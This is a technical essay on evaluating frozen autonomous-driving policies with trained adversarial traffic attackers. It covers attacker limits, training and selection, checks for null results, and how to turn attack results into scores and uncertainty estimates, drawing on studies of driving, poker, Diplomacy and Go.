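An adversary that obeys physical limits and traffic rules can still behave in ways no human driver would. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) classifies collisions by the relative position, speed and steering of the two vehicles, and treats some types as counter-intuitive, including very fast impacts from behind, T-shaped collisions and rear-to-rear collisions. All the collisions its method produced were of natural types. Filtering out the counter-intuitive types removes absurd attacks, but on a road network with junctions it would also remove side impacts, which are a familiar kind of real accident.

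ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, uses a graded measure instead. It starts from a model of natural traffic, trained on recorded driving, that gives each possible trajectory of the attacking vehicle a probability. The attacker may shift these probabilities to lower the driving policy's return, but only within a limit δ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from natural traffic. This divergence is the average, over the trajectories the attacker chooses, of

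ln (attacker's probability / natural probability)

An attacker that makes an event happen every time incurs a penalty of ln(1/p), where p is the event's natural probability. The penalty is 2.3 for a cut-in that occurs in one scene out of ten and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million manoeuvre. If the traffic model gives a manoeuvre zero probability, the penalty is infinite, so the attacker can never use it, however dangerous it is.

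The best attacker under such a limit is the one described earlier, which reweights natural traffic by exp(−return / τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly divergence from natural traffic is penalized. If two equally natural trajectories have returns that differ by τ, the one with the lower return becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other. In practice, ADV-0 pairs its candidate trajectories and trains its generator to favor the one in each pair that gives the driving policy the lower estimated return, while a penalty keeps the generator close to the original traffic model.

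Fixing τ does not fix δ, because the attacker's divergence from ordinary traffic also depends on the policy. In the earlier three-policy example with τ = 0.1, the divergence is about 1.5 against policy A, which has a serious weakness to cut-ins. It is zero against policy C, which crashes equally often under both attacks, because the attacker gains nothing by changing their mix. Testers who want every policy to face the same set of permitted attackers should therefore fix δ and adjust τ for each policy, or at least report each attacker's divergence.

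The paper also uses the divergence to connect simulated attacks with real traffic. It proves that the policy's return in real traffic is at least its return under attack minus

√2 × γ / (1 − γ) × V_max × √(average divergence)

where γ is the discount factor and V_max the largest possible return. With the common choice γ = 0.99, the first part comes to 140. Returns lie between −V_max and V_max, so the bound is informative only for divergences below about 0.0002. Even at τ = 1, where the attacker of policy A barely changes the traffic, the divergence is 0.008. The result gives a reason to stay close to natural traffic but no usable safety figure. It also assumes that real dangerous events lie within reach of the traffic model, which *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* itself calls a strong assumption.

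### Crashes or any loss of reward

ADV-0 attacks the policy's whole reward, partly because an attacker that pursues only collisions can overwhelm a driving policy that is still learning. The policy may then learn to avoid particular kinds of collision while other weaknesses remain. In an ablation, policies crashed somewhat more often when the attacker they trained against ranked its attacks by collisions alone.

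In a test of a frozen policy, the failures the attacker can find matter most. ADV-0's attacks made cars stall at intersections and stray from their reference paths without any collision, and these episodes would pass as successes if testers counted only crashes. But an attacker that also earns reward for delays may miss crashes. Testers who care about both can train one set of adversaries on crashes and another on the whole reward, and report the results separately.

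### Adjustable attack intensity

Guo and colleagues trained an attacker, ExamPPO, whose hostility the tester can set with a number α between 0 and π/2. Its reward at each step is

sin α × (disruption of the tested car) + cos α × (its own progress) + penalties and a collision term

The disruption part rewards the attacker for slowing the tested car, staying near it, braking hard close to it and blocking its path. The attacker observes α, so one network covers all levels. The table gives the percentage collision rates at an unsignalised intersection for a rule-based driving policy and two reinforcement-learning policies, one without memory and one with it.

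| Intensity (share of maximum α) | Rule-based | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 50% | 28 | 44 | 32 |
| 70% | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 90% | 98 | 96 | 98 |

The ranking of the three policies changes with the intensity of the attack. The policy with memory is clearly the worst at the two mildest levels, the one without memory is the worst in the middle, and all three crash almost every time at the strongest level. Guo and colleagues present the policy with memory as the most robust, which is hard to reconcile with its 30 per cent collision rate against the mildest attacker. A tester who had run only the strongest attack would have found no meaningful difference between the three. Task completion also needs to be measured, because the policy without memory never crashed at the two mildest levels but completed its task in only 62 and 46 per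 cent of episodes.

The scale is less smooth than the formula suggests, because the attacker loses one point for a collision at up to 30 per cent of the maximum α and gains one above that. This switch may explain some of the jump between the second and third levels. The same level can also have very different effects on different roads. At 90 per cent, the rule-based policy crashed in 98 per cent of episodes at the intersection but in only 16 per cent when merging.

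Changing α changes the attacker's reward but not the set of permitted attackers. At every level, the attacker can slow down, cruise or speed up. All five levels therefore bound the same W(π), and the lower ones add information about how much hostility it takes to make a policy fail.

### How tight the limits should be

Those who favour tight limits want each crash to reveal a mistake that developers can fix. Loose limits let the attacker win with traffic that could never occur, and training against such attacks may make the car overly cautious. But tight limits can hide real weaknesses, as the 30 m/s cap would have done for the reinforcement-learning network. They also build in the testers' beliefs about what other drivers do, and the test will leave out any rare manoeuvre that isn't in the traffic recordings.

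The size of the limit matters because adversaries tend to go right up to it. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studied an adversary that disturbed a car's own steering and acceleration by up to 20 per cent of their maximum, on a road without other traffic. When the adversary's reward was the exact opposite of the car's, the largest permitted disturbance was almost always its best choice. The paper therefore added a reward for small disturbances, so that the adversary would look for the weakest one that still caused a failure. In a test of a frozen policy, the mildest attack that causes a crash is likewise worth reporting alongside the most harmful one.

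No single limit settles the dispute, so testers should report harm at several. They can choose three or four nested attacker sets before the attack begins and test every policy under all of them. The sets might cap the lead car's braking at 4, 6 and 8 m/s². In an invented example, a policy's crash probability under these limits is 2, 15 and 60 per cent, and the game value is 0, 5 and 55 per cent. Its residual exploitability is then 2, 10 and 5 percentage points. Avoidable harm is greatest at the middle limit, while most of the crashes at the loosest limit would have happened to any driver. Reporting only the loosest limit would make the policy look dangerous on raw harm and fairly sound on residual exploitability, and would hide the larger avoidable harm at the middle limit.

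## Training fresh adversaries and checking that they are strong enough

A stronger attack brings the measured harm closer to W(π), so testers have to examine the attack as carefully as the policy.

### Preparing the policy and the scenes

Testers first save the policy's weights and switch off every process that could change them. They also need to freeze the running average and standard deviation that many training programs use to rescale each input, because some programs keep updating these figures whenever the policy drives. Suppose the average speed during co-training was 25 m/s, with a standard deviation of 5 m/s. A speed of 20 m/s then reaches the network as (20 − 25)/5 = −1. If thousands of episodes behind a slow lead car lower the running average to 15 m/s, the same speed reaches the network as (20 − 15)/5 = +1, and the car reacts as if it were going fast. The attackers would then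 face a different policy from the one intended for release.

The same applies to anything else that affects the policy's decisions, such as a safety filter or the amount of planning before each action. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) attacked their own program for a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. Their best attacker won 90.5 per cent of games against the standard program and 85.8 per cent when the program searched for additional moves before each turn, so the two versions are different policies even though their weights are identical.

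A policy that picks its actions partly at random should keep the same probabilities but use new random numbers in every episode. If the random numbers repeat, an attacker can memorise them. To prevent this, Bakhtin and colleagues had their attacker average three separately computed versions of the program's move probabilities, while the program moved according to a fourth.

Next, the testers divide the scenes (road layouts with starting positions and speeds) into three groups, one to train the attackers, one to compare them and one to measure the final harm. They should split the scenes by location or recording, because two scenes from the same minute of traffic at the same junction are nearly identical. An attacker with only 50 training scenes might learn a separate manoeuvre for each, and its crash rate in those scenes would then be a poor guide to its crash rate at other junctions. Developers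 should still examine crashes in the training scenes, since they are failures of the driving policy, but the harm estimate has to come from scenes that are new to the attacker and ideally to the driving policy too.

### Training and choosing the attackers

The choice of learning algorithm depends partly on the attacker's controls. For a lead car that can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate, testers can use deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the future reward of each option and picks the option with the highest estimate. For continuous steering and pedal commands, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common choice. It changes the probabilities of actions in small steps.

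In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in enough detail to replicate. They attacked Solly, their own program for a small version of Liar's Poker, a game in which players bid on how many times a digit appears across all hands. They trained each attacker for 1 million steps using deep Q-learning with small networks (three hidden layers of 64 units). In the three-player game, they trained a separate attacker for each seat, with frozen copies of Solly in the other two. Every 5,000 steps, they switched off the attacker's random exploration and measured its average reward over 1,000 rounds. They reported the average of the last ten measurements.

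A driving test can adopt most of this. Instead of a separate attacker for each seat, it can train one for each starting position, such as ahead of the car, beside it or in the oncoming lane. Switching off exploration during measurement is even more important in driving, because many attacks take several seconds. An attacker that picks a random action one time in ten has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of making 20 consecutive decisions with no random action, so leaving exploration on could hide an attack that would otherwise work every time.

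The testers then train several attackers independently, each with its own random seed, and plot the harm each one causes in the comparison scenes during training. If the curve is still rising at the end, they stopped too early. If it rises and then collapses, they should use the version saved at the peak. A curve that stays at zero is the hardest to interpret, because the attacker may never have had a success to learn from. The first success can also come very late, as it did for Kuutti and colleagues' attackers in one speed range.

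Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to learn to beat a policy. They point out that a chess program that loses only to one clever line of play is better than one that always resigns, although both have the same exploitability.

Finally, the testers keep the attacker that did the most harm in the comparison scenes. They run it again in the final group of scenes because the best of several noisy results is partly luck.

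### How much of the worst case trained attackers find

In small games a computer can calculate the best response exactly, so researchers can measure how much of the maximum possible gain a trained attacker achieves. Timbers and colleagues tested an attacker that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it achieved 94 per cent of the maximum against a player who moved at random and 97 per cent against a trained network. In Leduc poker, which uses a tiny deck, the figures were 86 and 93 per cent. When the researchers replaced the attacker's neural network with a lookup table, it achieved 97 per cent against the random player in Liar's Dice and over 99 per cent in Leduc poker. Much of the shortfall in Leduc poker therefore came from the network's approximations.

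The percentages may not carry over to a policy with only a few rare flaws, because these targets were easy to exploit. Both trained networks were slightly more exploitable than random play. Even a very simple target can defeat one kind of attacker. In a simplified version of full-size poker, Timbers and colleagues compared their learned attacker with local best response, an older method that looks a short way ahead and judges positions by a hand-written poker rule. The table shows the percentage of the exact exploitability that each method found.

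| Target's strategy | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100 | 99.7 |
| Always calls | 69 | 99.1 |
| Plays at random | 98.9 | 64.6 |

The hand-written rule assumes that the opponent will always call, so it suits the second target perfectly and the third badly. Each method missed about a third of the possible gain against one target, but the better method for each target found at least 98.9 per cent. Driving testers can likewise run a few scripted attacks, such as a sudden stop or a close cut-in, alongside the learned ones with little extra effort.

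A strong opponent can't replace an attacker trained against the policy being tested, so testers can't use an expert driver in place of the fresh adversary. In Leduc poker, a nearly optimal player won only 30 per cent of what was possible against the trained network, because it played well against everybody but didn't try to exploit this opponent's particular mistakes.

Testers can calculate the exact answer in a few driving settings too. If a car-following policy has no memory and its decisions depend only on the two speeds and the gap, those three numbers describe the whole situation s. Let W_k(s) be the highest crash probability that a permitted lead car can achieve with k steps left. It is 1 after a collision, and W_0(s) = 0 if there has been none. Otherwise

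W_k(s) = max, over permitted accelerations of the lead car, of the average of W_{k−1}(s′)

where s′ is the situation after the lead car has acted and the frozen policy has reacted. With 200 values for the gap and 100 for each speed, there are 2 million situations, few enough for an ordinary computer. Apart from rounding to this grid, the result is exact. Testers can then run their usual attack on the same policy and see what share of the worst case it finds, before they rely on it in settings too complicated for the calculation.

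### The failed attack on a chess program

Timbers and colleagues also trained their attacker against saved versions of a chess program modelled on AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The attacker learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps, but none of those saved after 100,000 steps or more.

The later versions may have been more robust, but Timbers and colleagues attribute the attack's failure against them to a lack of learning signal. The attacker was rewarded for winning but never won in its early play, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. Other details also suggest a weak attack. The finished program could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, so it was far from unbeatable. The attacker planned its moves against the program's network alone, but its actual opponent also used search. Nobody tuned the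 attack's settings for chess because of the computation required, although the amount of search had made an enormous difference in the smaller games. Three runs of the attack gave similar results, but all had the same handicaps.

This could happen on a road. Suppose a follower always crashes if the lead car slows, speeds up and brakes in one exact nine-second pattern, and never otherwise. The attacker chooses between braking, holding and accelerating once a second, gets one try per episode and starts by acting at random. There are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible patterns, so an attacker that drives at random for 2,500 episodes has about a 12 per cent chance of causing even one crash. If testers train five such attackers, there is a 53 per cent chance that none of them ever sees a crash, in which case the testers would report a perfect score for a policy whose true worst-case harm is 100 per cent.

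Real flaws usually tolerate some variation in timing, which makes them easier to find, and partial successes such as a shrinking gap can guide the attacker if the reward counts them. But the attack's success rate can stay at zero either because the policy is robust or because the attack is too weak, so this result can't establish robustness without separate evidence that the attack could have found a flaw.

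### Where the attacker starts

An attacker with random initial weights carries over no behavior from co-training, so it is the most likely to find a different kind of attack. It is also the least likely to succeed early, because it has to learn to control a vehicle before it can learn to cause a crash.

Testers can instead continue training the old training adversary against the frozen policy. The result counts as fresh because the policy never trained against the new version. This adversary can already drive and is partly adapted to its target. If the testers keep the original version among the candidates, the overfitting gap can't be negative, apart from sampling error. But the policy was trained throughout to resist this style of attack, and more training may only refine the style. An adversary that has always braked in front of the car will probably keep doing so, even if its controls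 would let it cut in.

As a compromise, testers can train an attacker against an early, weak checkpoint of the driving policy until the attacker regularly causes crashes, then move on to later checkpoints one by one. Each stage starts with an attacker that has recently been winning, which addresses the problem in the chess experiment.

Another way to avoid training an adversary from scratch is to start with a copy of the attacked policy. Timbers and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for chess, in which the attacker's networks are first trained to predict the results of the program playing against itself. Bakhtin and colleagues attacked their Diplomacy program, DORA, with an adversary that began with copies of DORA's two networks, one that proposes moves and one that evaluates positions. The attacker then continued DORA's own training procedure, except that before each turn it looked up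 the frozen program's move probabilities and optimised only its own side against them.

This attacker won 90.5 per cent of games, although DORA had beaten top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78 per cent. A second attacker, which treated DORA as a black box and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, won 77.0 per cent. The two attackers also differed in their learning algorithm and their access to DORA, so the 13.5-point difference cannot be attributed to the starting point alone. In a third version, Bakhtin and colleagues copied both networks but trained only the one that evaluates positions, and the win rate fell to 65.7 per cent. A copy of DORA should win about half its games against DORA, so the starting point gave the attacker plenty of early wins, and further training raised its win rate from there.

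A copy of the policy is less useful to an attacker in driving than in Diplomacy. Both sides in Diplomacy want to win the same game, whereas a driving policy has learned to avoid crashes, so a copy in the lead car would drive smoothly and cause almost none. It may be more useful to copy the value network, which many reinforcement learning algorithms train alongside the policy to estimate its future reward in each situation. A low estimate suggests that the policy is likely to do badly, so the attacker can aim for such situations. However, the estimate may be wrong exactly where the policy is weak. A Go program that Timbers and colleagues attacked kept predicting a win until the end of games it lost.

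None of these experiments compares the starting points with everything else held equal, so testers who can train several attackers should start some from random weights and others from trained weights.

### What access to the policy adds

An attacker with black-box access sees only how the car moves, and needs many episodes to learn the car's reactions by trial and error.

If testers can also query the policy's action in any situation, the attacker can plan by saving the simulator's state, trying a dozen manoeuvres from that point and keeping the one with the worst outcome. The searching attacker of Timbers and colleagues similarly used its access to the opponent's policy to work out which hidden cards were likely, given the bets so far. It did not use the actual cards, because a best response must not depend on them.

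The same distinction matters in driving. The best response is by definition tailored to the frozen policy, so an attacker may know the probabilities of the policy's actions. An attacker that knows which action the policy has just drawn at random has extra information, and testers should allow such an attacker only if the attacker set includes it.

With access to the weights, testers can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in the policy's inputs would change its output. Gradients are most useful to attackers that tamper with the inputs. An attacker that controls traffic would also need gradients through the simulator, but *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* notes that physical simulators are generally not differentiable. The weights also let testers read the policy's internal memory and value network, if it has them.

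Testers can use all this access during training without loosening the limits of the test. If the finished attacker drives using only permitted observations, it belongs to the permitted set, and the harm it causes is a valid lower bound on W(π) however it was trained. For example, testers can give full information to the network that evaluates the attacker's situation during training and discard that network afterwards. In-house testers therefore have little reason to restrict themselves to black-box training.

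When a policy is slow to run, testers may be tempted to train the adversary against a faster copy. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, earlier researchers did this with a Diplomacy program that needed several seconds per move, training a quick network to copy it and attacking that network. Bakhtin and colleagues sped up their training loop and attacked the real program instead. An adversary trained against a copy may exploit a mistake that the original doesn't make, and may miss a flaw that the copy didn't learn. Testers who train on a copy should at least measure the harm on the original.

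### The cost of a cheap selection rule

Scenario generators need less training because they propose several paths for the attacking vehicle and then choose one. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tested its generator, ADV-0, against driving policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policies crashed in 12.5 per cent of episodes when the generator chose paths by how natural they were, and in 36.3 per cent when it chose by estimated harm. Also training the generator to propose more harmful paths raised the crash rate to 40.7 per cent.

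ADV-0 estimates the harm of each proposed path by comparing it with the policy's stored recent drives, checking for overlaps and lost progress, and averaging the results. The car in a stored drive does not react to the new path, so this method can overrate an attack that the policy would easily dodge. It can also miss a feint, which works only because the car responds to it.

This shortcut left the policy with a return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 under full simulation, so it missed stronger attacks even among paths the generator had already proposed. Given two proposals, the rule identified the more harmful one 80 per cent of the time.

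The same check suggests a fix that needs little computation. The rule's top four candidates included the full simulation's choice in 84 per cent of cases, so testers can use the rule to make a shortlist and simulate only those four.

Labelling attacks with the shortcut rule instead of full simulation made little difference during co-training. Policies trained against attacks labelled by full simulation crashed in 23.7 per cent of test episodes, compared with 24.0 per cent for the shortcut rule. A training adversary only needs to be good enough for the policy to learn from, but in the final test every missed attack lowers the reported harm.

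### The training method changes the result

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares eight attack methods against a policy trained with PPO. The policy crashed in 13.9 to 69.6 per cent of episodes, depending on the method, and in 16.8 per cent with replayed traffic recordings. The least effective attack therefore caused crashes less often than traffic that was not attacking. The methods also differ in how they keep the traffic realistic, which may account for part of the range.

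Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, kept the rules of the attack the same and varied only how the attacker learned. Their attacker tampers with what the driving policy observes rather than controlling traffic, and it can do so up to four times in an episode of at most 30 steps. Each time, it picks a target action for the car, and a gradient calculation finds a small change to the observations that pushes the policy towards that action. The attacker earns a reward only if a collision follows.

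Plain attackers learned with PPO alone. Guided attackers also used PPO, with an added penalty for departing from an "expert", a set of networks trained to imitate earlier successful attacks. The penalty shrank as the guided attackers' results improved. The table gives the average percentage of episodes with a collision over five training runs, for driving policies trained with three common algorithms. Without an attack, each policy crashed in at most 2 per cent of episodes.

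| Driving policy | Left turn, plain | Left turn, guided | Merging, plain | Merging, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.7 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| SAC | 72.3 | 81.2 | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| TD3 | 39.2 | 80.5 | 65.5 | 56.0 |

In the left turn, the same TD3 policy looks like the most robust of the three under the plain attack but is almost the worst under the guided one. Anyone choosing between the policies based on plain attacks would have picked the wrong one.

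The plain runs also varied widely, which the average does not show. Against the TD3 policy in the left turn, their standard deviation was 22.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the guided runs. The best plain attacker must have done considerably better than the average of 39.2 per cent, so testers who kept the strongest of five would have underestimated the danger by less than those who relied on the average. Guidance made success more reliable, but it is unclear whether it raised the highest harm beyond what five plain runs could reach.

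Guidance can also weaken an attacker. In the merging scene, the unguided attackers did more harm to the TD3 policy than the guided ones. When Fan and colleagues tested the expert alone against the PPO policy, it caused collisions in 51 per cent of left turns but only 16 per cent of merges. They also prove that a fixed penalty for deviating from an imperfect expert keeps the attacker from reaching its optimum, so they let the penalty shrink. But it shrinks only as the attacker improves, so an attacker that follows a poor expert may continue to be penalised for deviating from it.

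These percentages show that the choice of training method can double a policy's measured vulnerability and change its rank, so testers should use at least two methods on every policy they compare. The percentages don't measure how much harm hostile traffic could do, since no vehicle in the experiment was trying to cause a crash.

### Checking a null result

When every attacker fails, testers should first run the same attack on a policy they know to be weak, such as an early checkpoint. Dewey and colleagues did this in effect when they attacked Solly at different stages of its training. Their attackers earned about 1.0 unit per round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps and about 0.25 against later versions, where 2 would mean winning every round with a successful bid. The score against the early version shows that the attack worked. But the chess attacker of Timbers and colleagues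 also beat an early version, then found nothing against the later ones. Testing on an early checkpoint can expose programming errors, such as a reward with the wrong sign, but it can't show that the attack is strong enough for a good policy.

Finding a planted flaw is a harder test for the attackers. The testers copy the finished policy and add a rule that makes the copy fail in a rare situation. For example, the copy might not brake for two seconds whenever the lead car has slowed below 15 m/s and then accelerated for four seconds. The testers use a scripted lead car to confirm that the flaw causes crashes, and ordinary test drives to confirm that it rarely shows up otherwise. They then run the full attack on the copy with the same budget as before, without giving the attackers any information about the flaw.

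Suppose two of five attackers find the planted flaw. If each attacker has a 40 per cent chance of finding a flaw of this difficulty, all five would miss a similar one about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). Five attackers are too few to estimate that chance precisely, and the real policy's flaws may be harder to find than the planted one. Testers can improve the check by planting several flaws of increasing difficulty, with triggers that take two, four and six seconds to set up, each in its own copy of the policy.

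If the attackers miss the planted flaws, or if the testers want more confidence, the testers can train the attackers for longer. Doubling the training budget two or three times and reporting the harm at each stage is more informative than one long run, because it shows whether the result has stopped changing. But if an attacker has not yet received any reward, more training will help only if it eventually succeeds by chance.

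Changing the algorithm helps when the attackers learn but all settle on the same mediocre behaviour. The new algorithm has to look for exploits in a different way. Dewey and colleagues tried a network with hidden layers four times as large and did not get a higher score, which suggests that network size was not the limit. But the larger network used the same learning method, so it could have missed the same exploits, which is why they call their score a lower bound. Testers who began with deep Q-learning could switch to PPO, or to a search that tries manoeuvres directly in the simulator.

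A denser reward addresses the lack of signal directly. Instead of rewarding only crashes, testers can also reward progress towards one. They have to do this carefully, because an attacker that earns points for a small gap may prefer tailgating to crashing, as in the reward used in *ARC*. One safe method starts from a danger score Φ(s) between 0 and 1, such as the braking the car needs to avoid a collision divided by the braking it has available, capped at 1. At each step the attacker receives an additional

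γ Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is its discount factor. Over an episode these terms cancel, except for the first and the last. If the testers set Φ to zero when the episode ends, the discounted total is −Φ(starting situation), whatever the attacker does. The extra reward therefore can't change which attack is best, but it tells the attacker immediately whether a manoeuvre has made things more dangerous. The final measurement still counts only the harm H.

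After any of these changes, testers should attack the planted flaws again and report the hardest one the attackers found alongside the null result. Zero crashes is much better evidence if the attackers regularly find a six-second trigger than if they miss a two-second one.

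## Turning attack results into a score

Attacks on a frozen policy produce thousands of episodes, which testers have to reduce to a figure that others can compare. Published studies use three figures: the number of crashes while the attacker is learning, the harm the attacker causes once trained, and how much training it needs before it first succeeds. A policy can do well on one of these and badly on another.

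### Training crashes, final harm and effort

As an invented example, suppose testers attack two policies, D and E, for 2,500 training episodes each. D has a mild flaw that is easy to find. Its attacker causes the first crash at episode 100 and then causes crashes in 10 per cent of episodes. E has a severe flaw that is hard to find. Its attacker causes no crashes until episode 2,300, then causes crashes in 80 per cent of episodes.

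| | D | E |
|---|---|---|
| Episode of the first crash | 100 | 2,300 |
| Crashes in 2,500 training episodes | 240 | 160 |
| Crashes if training continues to 5,000 episodes | 490 | 2,160 |
| Crash probability with the finished attacker | 10% | 80% |

The finished attacker against E is eight times as harmful, even though E looks safer on the first two rows. The number of crashes during training depends on both how early the attacker succeeds and how much harm it then does, so the ranking changes with the length of training. Dividing that number by the number of episodes gives a valid lower bound on W(π), but for E the bound is only 6.4 per cent, while the finished attacker achieves 80 per cent.

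Both attack studies by Kuutti and colleagues report the number of crashes during the attackers' training and the episode of the first crash, but neither reports a separate test of the finished attackers. In *ARC*, the policy co-trained with 10 adversaries had fewer crashes than the one co-trained with 50 (224 against 320), but its first crash came earlier (episode 532 against 775). The two measures therefore favor different policies, and neither shows which policy a finished attacker would harm more.

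### Attack effort as a measure

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) defines effort as the least computation needed, by any training method, to train an attacker that beats a policy in a stated share of games. For driving, the threshold could be a crash in 10 per cent of episodes, which depends less on luck than the first crash does. A test can only give an upper limit on effort, because another training method might need less computation. In Go, the effort needed to win half the games is never more than the computation that trained the policy, because a copy of the policy would win half. This limit doesn't apply to driving, because a copy of a careful driver doesn't cause crashes.

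Effort matters most when attackers get few attempts. But once somebody has found an attack, others may be able to repeat it easily, so high effort does not make up for high harm. Effort and harm can also change independently. Timbers and colleagues found that their attacker took much longer to learn to beat a Go program when the program searched more moves, but the attacker still ended up winning reliably.

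Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, found a similar split in the seven-player version of Diplomacy. One attack on their programs used little computation, considering moves a human might make and sampling only a few of the opponents' possible replies. A stronger attack also used the target program's own networks. As the programs trained, the low-computation attack became less effective, but the strongest attack they found remained about as effective. Against six copies of a final program, the strongest attackers won 48 per cent of the time, while an equally strong player would win about 14 per cent.

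*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used effort as its main score. In one experiment, two players on a grid scored points by hitting each other with a light beam. Some of the target policies had trained by self-play, against copies of themselves, and others against a population of up to 80 opponents. An attack succeeded once the attacker outscored its target. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat the self-play policies, and nearly twice as many to beat those trained with 80 opponents.

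The ranking reversed when the attackers trained for longer. By 50 million steps, they were outscoring the population-trained policies on average but had become worse against the self-play policies. Czempin and Gleave suspect that attack training was less stable against self-play. Keeping the best saved version of each attacker largely prevents such a reversal.

Tseng and colleagues also express effort as a share of the computation used to train the policy, which can also change the ranking. Each self-play policy in the light-beam game trained for 25 million steps, and the average attack took up to 60 per cent as many. Training a policy with 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps in total, so an attack of nearly 30 million steps was less than 1.5 per cent of that. The share makes the population-trained policy look much easier to attack even though attacking it took more steps, so testers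 who report the share should also report the number of steps.

Effort also depends on how the testers search. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained five driving agents in the TORCS simulator and looked for track shapes that made them hit a wall. For the median agent, random testing needed about 1,000 episodes to find a crash, while a search that had learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent needed 5. Effort figures are comparable only if the testers used the same attack.

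A score has to account for attack runs that never succeed. In their 2020 paper, Kuutti and colleagues enter the average first crash as episode 0.0 where no attacker caused one. Sorting the results by that column would rank the safest cases as the easiest to attack. Another entry, 922.3, can't be the average of five whole numbers, so it must omit at least one of the five runs, probably because that run found no crash. Leaving out such runs makes a policy look easier to attack than it was. Suppose three attackers first succeed at episodes 900, 1,400 and 2,000, and two fail within 2,500. The average of the successes is 1,433, but the median of all five runs is 2,000. Testers should record the failures as "more than 2,500" and report the median, or the number of attackers that succeeded within each budget.

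### The strongest of several attackers

In another invented example, testers train five attackers against one policy and run each finished attacker in 500 new episodes. The attackers cause 5, 10, 15, 20 and 200 crashes. The average crash rate is 10 per cent and the highest is 40 per cent.

Residual exploitability depends on the highest rate, because W(π) is a maximum over attackers and a hostile driver who knew the fifth attack would have no reason to use the others. The average mostly reflects how reliably the training method produces good attackers. Adding five attackers that never caused a crash would lower the average to 5 per cent but leave the policy just as vulnerable.

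However, the highest of several measured rates is biased upward because it partly reflects luck. If all five attackers had a true crash rate of 10 per cent, the highest measured rate would still average about 11.6 per cent. The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of episodes. If the testers chose among 250 saved versions, each tested in only 100 episodes, and all had a true rate of 10 per cent and independent results, the highest measured rate would average about 19 per cent.

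A rerun in the scenes kept back for the final measurement removes this bias, provided the testers report only the rerun. If the fifth attacker causes 190 crashes in its 500 new episodes, its estimated crash rate is 38 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 34 to 42 per cent. The drop from 40 to 38 per cent is mostly noise here, since the fifth attacker was so far ahead that luck hardly affected the choice. The rerun matters more when several attackers have similar crash rates. If the rerun gives a disappointingly low rate, the testers should not rerun the next attacker and report the higher of the two results, because that would bring the bias back.

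The highest rate also tends to rise with the number of attackers, so a policy that faced 20 attackers has had a harder test than one that faced five. Testers who compare policies should give each the same number of attackers and the same training budget.

### Uncertainty over episodes and over attackers

The interval of 34 to 42 per cent covers only the luck of the 500 episodes. It assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful if they come from a few locations. Suppose the testers used 20 junctions with 25 episodes at each, and that outcomes at the same junction have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then larger by a factor of

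1 + (25 − 1) × 0.2 = 5.8

The 500 episodes carry about as much information as 86 independent ones, so the interval widens to about 28 to 48 per cent. Adding junctions would narrow the interval more effectively than adding episodes at the same junctions.

When an attacker causes no crashes, the usual formula for the interval gives a width of zero, which is plainly wrong. The upper limit p should instead solve

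(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of episodes. For 500 episodes, p is about 0.6 per cent, so a higher crash rate would have produced at least one crash with a probability of more than 95 per cent. Tseng and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which apply the same reasoning to any number of successes. Uesato and colleagues point out that showing a failure rate to be below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. At 95 per cent confidence and with no failures, it takes about 3/ε, or 30,000 episodes for a rate of one in 10,000.

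The limit of 0.6 per cent applies only to the attacker that the testers ran, and running more episodes with it would give no information about attackers they did not find. In the example, four of the five attackers caused crashes in at most 4 per cent of episodes. Testers who had trained only those four could have run each for a million episodes and still missed the fifth, which works 38 per cent of the time.

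If each training run finds a flaw with probability q, the chance that k independent runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ᵏ

If each run has a probability q = 0.2 of finding the flaw, five runs all miss it 33 per cent of the time, and it takes 14 runs to bring that below 5 per cent. In practice the testers don't know q. One success in five runs suggests 0.2, but the 95 per cent interval is about 0.005 to 0.72. If all five runs fail, the testers can rule out only values above about 0.45, so the policy could still have a flaw that 40 per cent of runs would find. These figures also assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be, particularly if the attackers all started from the same trained weights. If the training method can never find the flaw, q is zero and extra runs won't help.

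Failed attack runs can make one version of a policy look safer than another. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program through nine rounds of attack and defence. Three intermediate versions held up fairly well against the attackers trained to beat them, but the final attacker beat every version. The team concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training and that the three versions were no more robust than the last. Testers with several policies can check for this by running every finished attacker against every policy, which takes little compute.

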